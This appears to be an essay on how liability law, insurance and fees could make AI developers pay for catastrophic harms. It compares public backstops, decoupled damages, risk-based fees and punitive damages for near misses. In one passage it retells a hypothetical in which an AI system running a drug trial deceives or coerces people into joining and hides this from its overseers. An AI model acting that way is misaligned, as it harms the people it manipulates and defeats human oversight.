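A harder problem is that the mutual's members might prefer easy standards. In negligence cases, courts tend to judge a company against normal practice in its industry. Trout concedes that an insurer covering a whole industry could therefore save money by keeping normal practice undemanding. The insurer would help its worst members catch up but might resist research showing that all of them should do more. Strict liability would remove this incentive, because the mutual would pay for the damage however common the mistake was.

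### Starting at $500 million or $20 billion

The next table shows who would save money if inspections cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. In this example, private insurers or a mutual cover everything below the public layer, and the figures exclude any money the government later recovers from the developer.

| Public layer starts at | Private insurers or mutual save | Government saves |
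|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $2.5 million a year | $247.5 million a year |
| $20 billion | $100 million a year | $150 million a year |

The government would gain the most from inspections in both cases, but officials don't keep the money they save. Starting public coverage at the higher loss level gives private insurers, who do keep their savings, forty times as much financial incentive to inspect.

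A public layer that started at $500 million would displace little of the insurance sold today. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might cover a frontier developer for a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. But if the public layer were free, developers would have much less reason to form a mutual, since they would be paying it for protection that the government already provided.

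Starting the public layer at $20 billion leaves a gap of $19.5 billion. If each developer filled it with its own captive insurer, no outsider would have a reason to inspect the developer, so Trout would bar that arrangement. A mutual would do better, but a start-up with $2 billion couldn't pay a $4 billion share of another member's disaster, so smaller companies would need smaller shares and the largest developers would have to pay more.

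Congress could also have private insurers or a mutual keep 20 percent of the losses between $500 million and $20 billion. The same inspections would then save them about $22 million a year, giving them nearly nine times as much reason to inspect as they would have under a public layer that paid everything above $500 million. They would still bear at most $4.4 billion of any one disaster.

Wherever the loss threshold for public cover is first set, it would need to rise as private insurers became willing to cover more. A $500 million threshold written into a 2027 law might displace almost no private insurance at first but a great deal a few years later, when the companies that benefited from it would be lobbying to keep it.

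## Whether victims can be paid without relieving developers

A legislature can set what the developer pays separately from what victims receive, which economists call decoupling, so it doesn't have to choose between compensating victims and giving the developer a reason to be careful. Arguments over backstops often assume that one sum of money has to do both. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI because he thinks it makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate people, and he cares more about preventing catastrophes.

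### Setting the payment and the award separately

In an ordinary lawsuit, the winner receives what the loser pays, leaving aside legal costs. Polinsky and Che (1991), in *Decoupling Liability*, showed that society can usually do better. They assumed that a company chooses its spending on care, c, to minimize

c + p(c) × F(x) × (y + b)

Here p(c) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the company spends more on care. The victim's award is x, and F(x) is the chance that a victim will sue. The company pays y if it loses, plus legal costs of b.

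Suppose a company pays $900,000 to each victim who sues, spends $100,000 on lawyers each time, and 60 percent of victims sue. Each injury costs it $600,000 on average. If the law raises what the company pays to $1.4 million but cuts what victims receive until only 40 percent sue, each injury still costs the company $600,000 on average. The company therefore takes the same care, but a third fewer cases go to court. The same adjustment works from any starting point, so Polinsky and Che concluded that the company's payment should be as high as its wealth or fairness allows.

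In that example the government keeps the difference. When Polinsky and Che wrote, some states did this with punitive damages, which courts add to punish or deter. A winning plaintiff kept 67 percent of such damages in Colorado, 40 percent in Florida and 25 percent in some Iowa cases.

For very large harms, victims should get more than the developer pays. Once a developer is paying all it can afford, the only way to make it more careful is to make a lawsuit more likely, and a bigger award does that. If a developer with $40 billion caused $100 billion of damage, it would pay the $40 billion and the government would add $60 billion. This is the "public payment only" rule from the first table. Polinsky and Che's reasoning gives little support to a cap below what the developer can pay, although they accept that a lower payment may be better if the injurer is especially risk-averse.

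A government that topped up awards would run into several problems:

- People could invent losses. After a weekend of corrupted ledgers, it would be hard to tell a business that lost its invoices from one that never sent them.
- Cases would be harder to settle. If a victim expects $1 million at trial and the developer expects to pay $400,000, they won't agree on a figure unless the government adds to settlements too, or a trial would be very expensive.
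- Hospitals that expected full payment would have less reason to keep backups of their records.
- The government would have to collect. Victims who already had their money would gain nothing by helping it sue, and officials might not want to bankrupt a company whose models the military used.

Choi and Sanchirico (2004), in *Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose?*, raised a different objection to the original argument. The amount at stake affects how hard each side fights, and once they took this into account, lowering what plaintiffs receive and raising what defendants pay no longer always improved welfare. This is a good reason to doubt that decoupling saves legal costs, but it matters less for a catastrophe, where the main reason for decoupling is that the developer can't pay everyone.

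### Whether a fee can replace liability

A government that wanted to keep a liability cap could charge developers for it. In the earlier two-company example, each developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster, which does $272 billion of damage on average. With a $15 billion cap, the public layer costs the government an average of $2.57 billion a year for each developer. Suppose each developer has to pay that amount.

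A flat fee would discourage activity, because a developer that expected to earn less than $2.57 billion a year from frontier models would have a reason to leave the business. The fee would not encourage care, because it would stay the same whether or not a company prevented a disaster. Preventing one would still save the company the $15 billion it would otherwise have owed.

If the fee followed the true risk, a company that halved its chance of disaster would save $1.285 billion a year in fees and $75 million in expected damages. The total, $1.36 billion, is exactly what the precaution is worth to society. The company would also have a reason to build the switch that reduces a $200 billion disaster to $20 billion, because it would cut the fee by $540 million a year.

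In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell (2010) explains that a flat fee, such as a tax on the oil a tanker carries, can't easily take account of precautions like a stronger hull or a better-trained crew. In his model, a shipowner who faces only the tax therefore takes no precautions. A flat fee based on average risk would also overcharge careful developers. If one developer has a 1 in 100 yearly chance of disaster and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the careful one would pay about $1.2 billion a year too much and the careless one would pay too little by the same amount.

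Shavell recommends keeping full liability and using a tax only for the harm that liability misses. He models injurers whom nobody sues, but bankruptcy leaves a similar gap. He also points out that a company can often afford a tax on the harm it is likely to cause even when it couldn't pay for the harm itself.

The next table shows how much each of the two companies would save, in damages and fees, for every average disaster it prevented.

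| Rule | Company worth $30 billion | Company worth $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no fee | $24 billion | $172 billion |
| $15 billion cap, flat fee | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| $15 billion cap, fee that follows risk | $272 billion | $272 billion |
| No cap, flat fee for the harm it can't pay for | $24 billion | $172 billion |
| No cap, fee that follows risk for that harm | $272 billion | $272 billion |

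A cap wouldn't weaken developers' incentive to be careful if the fee were accurate, but in practice it would be inaccurate, and the error matters much more for rich companies. Without a cap, halving the risk saves the trillion-dollar company $860 million a year in expected damages. With a cap, it saves only $75 million, so the company's fee would have to fall by $785 million, or 61 percent of the reduction an accurate fee would provide, to give it as much reason to be careful. For the $30 billion company, the figure is only 3.5 percent, because the possibility of bankruptcy already removes most of its incentive. Even a crude fee could therefore make a start-up more careful than liability does, but the government would have to measure Google's precautions rather well to replace its liability with a fee.

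Keeping liability uncapped avoids that risk, but the fees would be hard on small companies. The smaller company would owe $2.48 billion a year, compared with $1 billion for the larger one, because it would leave more harm uncompensated. Few start-ups could pay 8 percent of their value every year, so most would have to show that they were safer or stop training frontier models. That result is reasonable if the invented odds are right, but it would leave the industry to a few very large companies.

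### What existing funds do to the injurer

The federal vaccine injury program pays victims without charging manufacturers more when their vaccines cause more harm. Its money comes from a tax of $0.75 per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot carries a tax of $2.25, according to HRSA (2025), the agency that runs the program. The program covers medical bills, lost wages and legal fees, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. If a listed injury appears within a set period, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it unless someone shows another cause, according to American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*.

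A similar presumption would help a hospital that couldn't prove which AI agent had corrupted its records. But a manufacturer whose vaccine caused twice as many injuries would pay the same tax, and manufacturers are generally immune from claims over unavoidable side effects, as PolicyRisk notes. The program can ignore how careful a manufacturer is because regulators examine each vaccine before anyone sells it. A similar AI fund would need a regulator to examine each AI system before it is sold.

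The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is closer to what Polinsky and Che had in mind for large harms. It can pay people whom the polluter hasn't paid, and the government then tries to recover the money from the polluter. Trout criticizes the fund's flat tax on oil, but the tax matters less to a company that expects to repay whatever the fund spends. The law limits what many polluters owe, unless they were grossly negligent or broke certain federal safety rules.

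*Liability and organizational choice* (2002) reports that oil companies contracted out less after their liability rose following the *Exxon Valdez* spill. They might instead have hired more contractors with too little money to be worth suing. One explanation is that a contractor with nothing to lose takes less care, and its accidents can cost the oil company more than it saves by using the contractor. This is mildly reassuring if the worry is that AI developers might move risky work into a poorly funded subsidiary. It is only indirect evidence about care, because it concerns who did the work rather than how carefully they did it.

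New Zealand went much further in 1974, when it replaced most lawsuits over accidental injuries with a public scheme that pays regardless of fault. Employers pay levies that vary with the danger of their industry, so they reflect risk better than the vaccine tax does. But those levies mostly reflect injuries to workers, and a company whose product hurts strangers doesn't pay more for it. The scheme would pay a patient injured by an AI agent, but not a shop whose invoices the agent had lost. Its effect on how careful people are is hard to measure, because the country changed the rule for everyone at once and left no similar group that could still sue.

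Congress created the September 11 victims' fund less than two weeks after the attacks, in a law that also limited the airlines' liability to their insurance. Anyone who filed a claim gave up the right to sue the airlines. The law can't have made the airlines less careful before the attacks, since nobody knew it was coming. But other industries may have come to expect similar help, which is how charity hazard begins. Setting up a fund for AI victims in advance could at least keep a later Congress from hastily giving away their claims, or make doing so more politically embarrassing.

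### Charging before a disaster

Trout has proposed a compulsory indemnity program that would try to base its fees on risk. Any developer training a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts would estimate their probabilities in a regular survey. Developers would have to take part in the survey too, since they know things about their models that outsiders don't.

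The survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and answers that are more common than predicted earn a bonus. Suppose 40 percent of experts say the chance of a disaster is above 1 percent, but the group predicted that only 25 percent would. In a simplified version of the method, those experts each score ln(40/25), or about 0.47, and the rest each score ln(60/75), or about −0.22. People tend to think an opinion is more common if they hold it themselves, so each expert should expect an honest answer to score best, provided most of the others answer honestly.

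A developer has a reason to lie, because a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout suggests that the government ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. The developer could still gain by exaggerating the danger of its rivals' models, so independent experts would need to heavily outnumber developers. Trout would also fine companies that coordinate their answers and bar companies from polling the experts just before the survey. These defenses seem adequate against crude attempts to game the survey, though Trout acknowledges the method needs more testing.

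A harder problem is that honest experts can be wrong. If they put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100, the fee will be a tenth of what it should be. They may also know little about how carefully a particular company works. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the company's algorithms. Unless the survey could also measure the quality of each developer's testing, two developers with the same adjusted computing power would pay the same fee, and the fee would have the same weakness as Shavell's tax on oil.

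The AI Frontiers proposal would let investors in catastrophe bonds set the basic price and add a surcharge based on an independent safety index. Investors lose money if they misjudge the risk, so they may assess it more carefully than people answering a survey. But someone would still have to judge each company's precautions for the index, and the first bonds would price only a small part of a $100 billion loss.

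Charging a developer in advance, rather than after a loss, can give it a reason to prevent human extinction, which would leave no victims, courts or Treasury. Trout points out that governments, like developers, are judgment-proof against existential risks, so their promise to pay afterward is worthless.

Trout would spend the fees on AI safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many supporters. Under the usual formula, a project that received $1 million from each of five developers would end up with $25 million, while one that received $5 million from a single developer would get nothing extra. If the government spent the fees this way, it would have to borrow to pay victims after a disaster. That wouldn't weaken the developers' incentives, because those depend on what they pay, not on how the government spends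 it. But Congress would have to admit that it had no money set aside for victims.

### Charging for near misses

Weil would wait to make the estimate until something has gone wrong. He proposes punitive damages for small accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from the humans in charge. The drug then does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants.

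Suppose a jury finds that using the system had created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk was worth $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one victim's award:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that is too large for anyone to pay, $2 billion in the example. CP is the victim's loss and CT is the total loss for all the victims, so each participant's share is 1 in 100. EP measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of that measure for all the injuries. EP and EA are equal in the example.

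The last part of the formula is meant to prevent gaming. A developer could train its system to avoid small, embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely, and Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes that his plan could encourage this. If a precaution halved the injuries but cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10 percent, EP would be 0.2. If the average were 1, each award would fall from $20 million to $4 million. Companies would then have less reason to focus on precautions that do little to prevent a catastrophe. But a jury might find EP very hard to estimate.

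Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger, and that a jury would at least know how the system failed. He is right that Trout's experts would have to guess earlier and with less information. But a jury gets that evidence only if a small accident happens first. If one in ten dangerous systems had such an accident, developers would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Courts would have to raise the award to $20 billion to make up for the nine systems that had none. Weil accepts that his plan works badly if developers expect such accidents to be rare, and would add compulsory insurance partly for that reason.

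The legal obstacles are formidable. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a disaster that never happened. The punitive award in his example is 200 times the harm done, but the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times the harm or more would satisfy the Constitution's due process guarantee. In 2007 it ruled that juries can't use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice, and Weil thinks legislation is more likely to succeed than a lawsuit, but the law would still have to survive a constitutional challenge.

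His plan can also bankrupt the developer, which it was supposed to avoid. He discusses a system with a 1 in 1 million chance of causing human extinction. If a court valued each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, the punitive damages would be $80 billion. A company worth $30 billion couldn't pay that, though one worth $1 trillion probably could.

Separating what the developer pays from what the patients receive would improve Weil's plan. The patients don't need $20 million each for injuries worth $100,000, and the developer's incentive would be the same if most of the money went elsewhere. Sharkey (2021), in *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages*, supports sending damages to funds that remedy wider harm. Punitive damages for near misses could go into a fund for victims of later AI disasters, whom those damages would not otherwise help. The patients would still need a large enough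 share to make suing worthwhile.

### Making competitors pay the rest

Friedman proposes that when a frontier developer can't pay for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should pay what remains. He calls this shared residual liability and models it on state guaranty funds, through which healthy insurers pay the customers of a failed one. The companies pay for damage that has already happened, so nobody has to estimate the probability of a disaster to work out the total bill.

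Suppose the $30 billion company does $200 billion of damage and has four rivals worth $1 trillion each. The company pays everything it has, and the rivals split the remaining $170 billion equally, paying $42.5 billion each. Victims are compensated in full without public money, and the company at fault gets no relief. Its rivals also have a strong reason to find out beforehand whether it is being careless.

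Friedman would divide the bill according to how risky each company is, using measures such as computing power and AI revenue. These mostly measure activity, so the formula wouldn't reward extra care. A company that spent another month testing its model would owe the same share as before. The formula would also give companies a reason to move computing or revenue into businesses that it didn't count.

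Payments from rivals relieve the company at fault unless it has to run out of money first. Friedman thinks this requirement is probably the cleanest way to limit moral hazard, but he would consider exceptions. If a company were close to a major safety breakthrough, for example, its failure might set back work that could protect everyone. He suggests that rivals' payments could then be loans to the company. Even then, the exception could become the norm, because every frontier developer would claim to be close to a safety breakthrough, some of them sincerely.

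The plan also depends on ordinary liability law. If victims can't prove the first company was legally responsible, its rivals owe nothing either. Friedman treats this as a reason to combine his plan with other reforms, and strict liability would be the obvious one.

Even together, the companies might not have enough money. Weil estimates that making several parties jointly liable increases the largest harm they could pay for less than tenfold. A disaster would also lower every developer's share price, just when the rivals needed to raise money. If the $30 billion company did $2 trillion of damage and each rival's value fell to $200 billion, the five companies together could pay at most $830 billion. Victims would still be owed $1.17 trillion, which only the government could plausibly pay.
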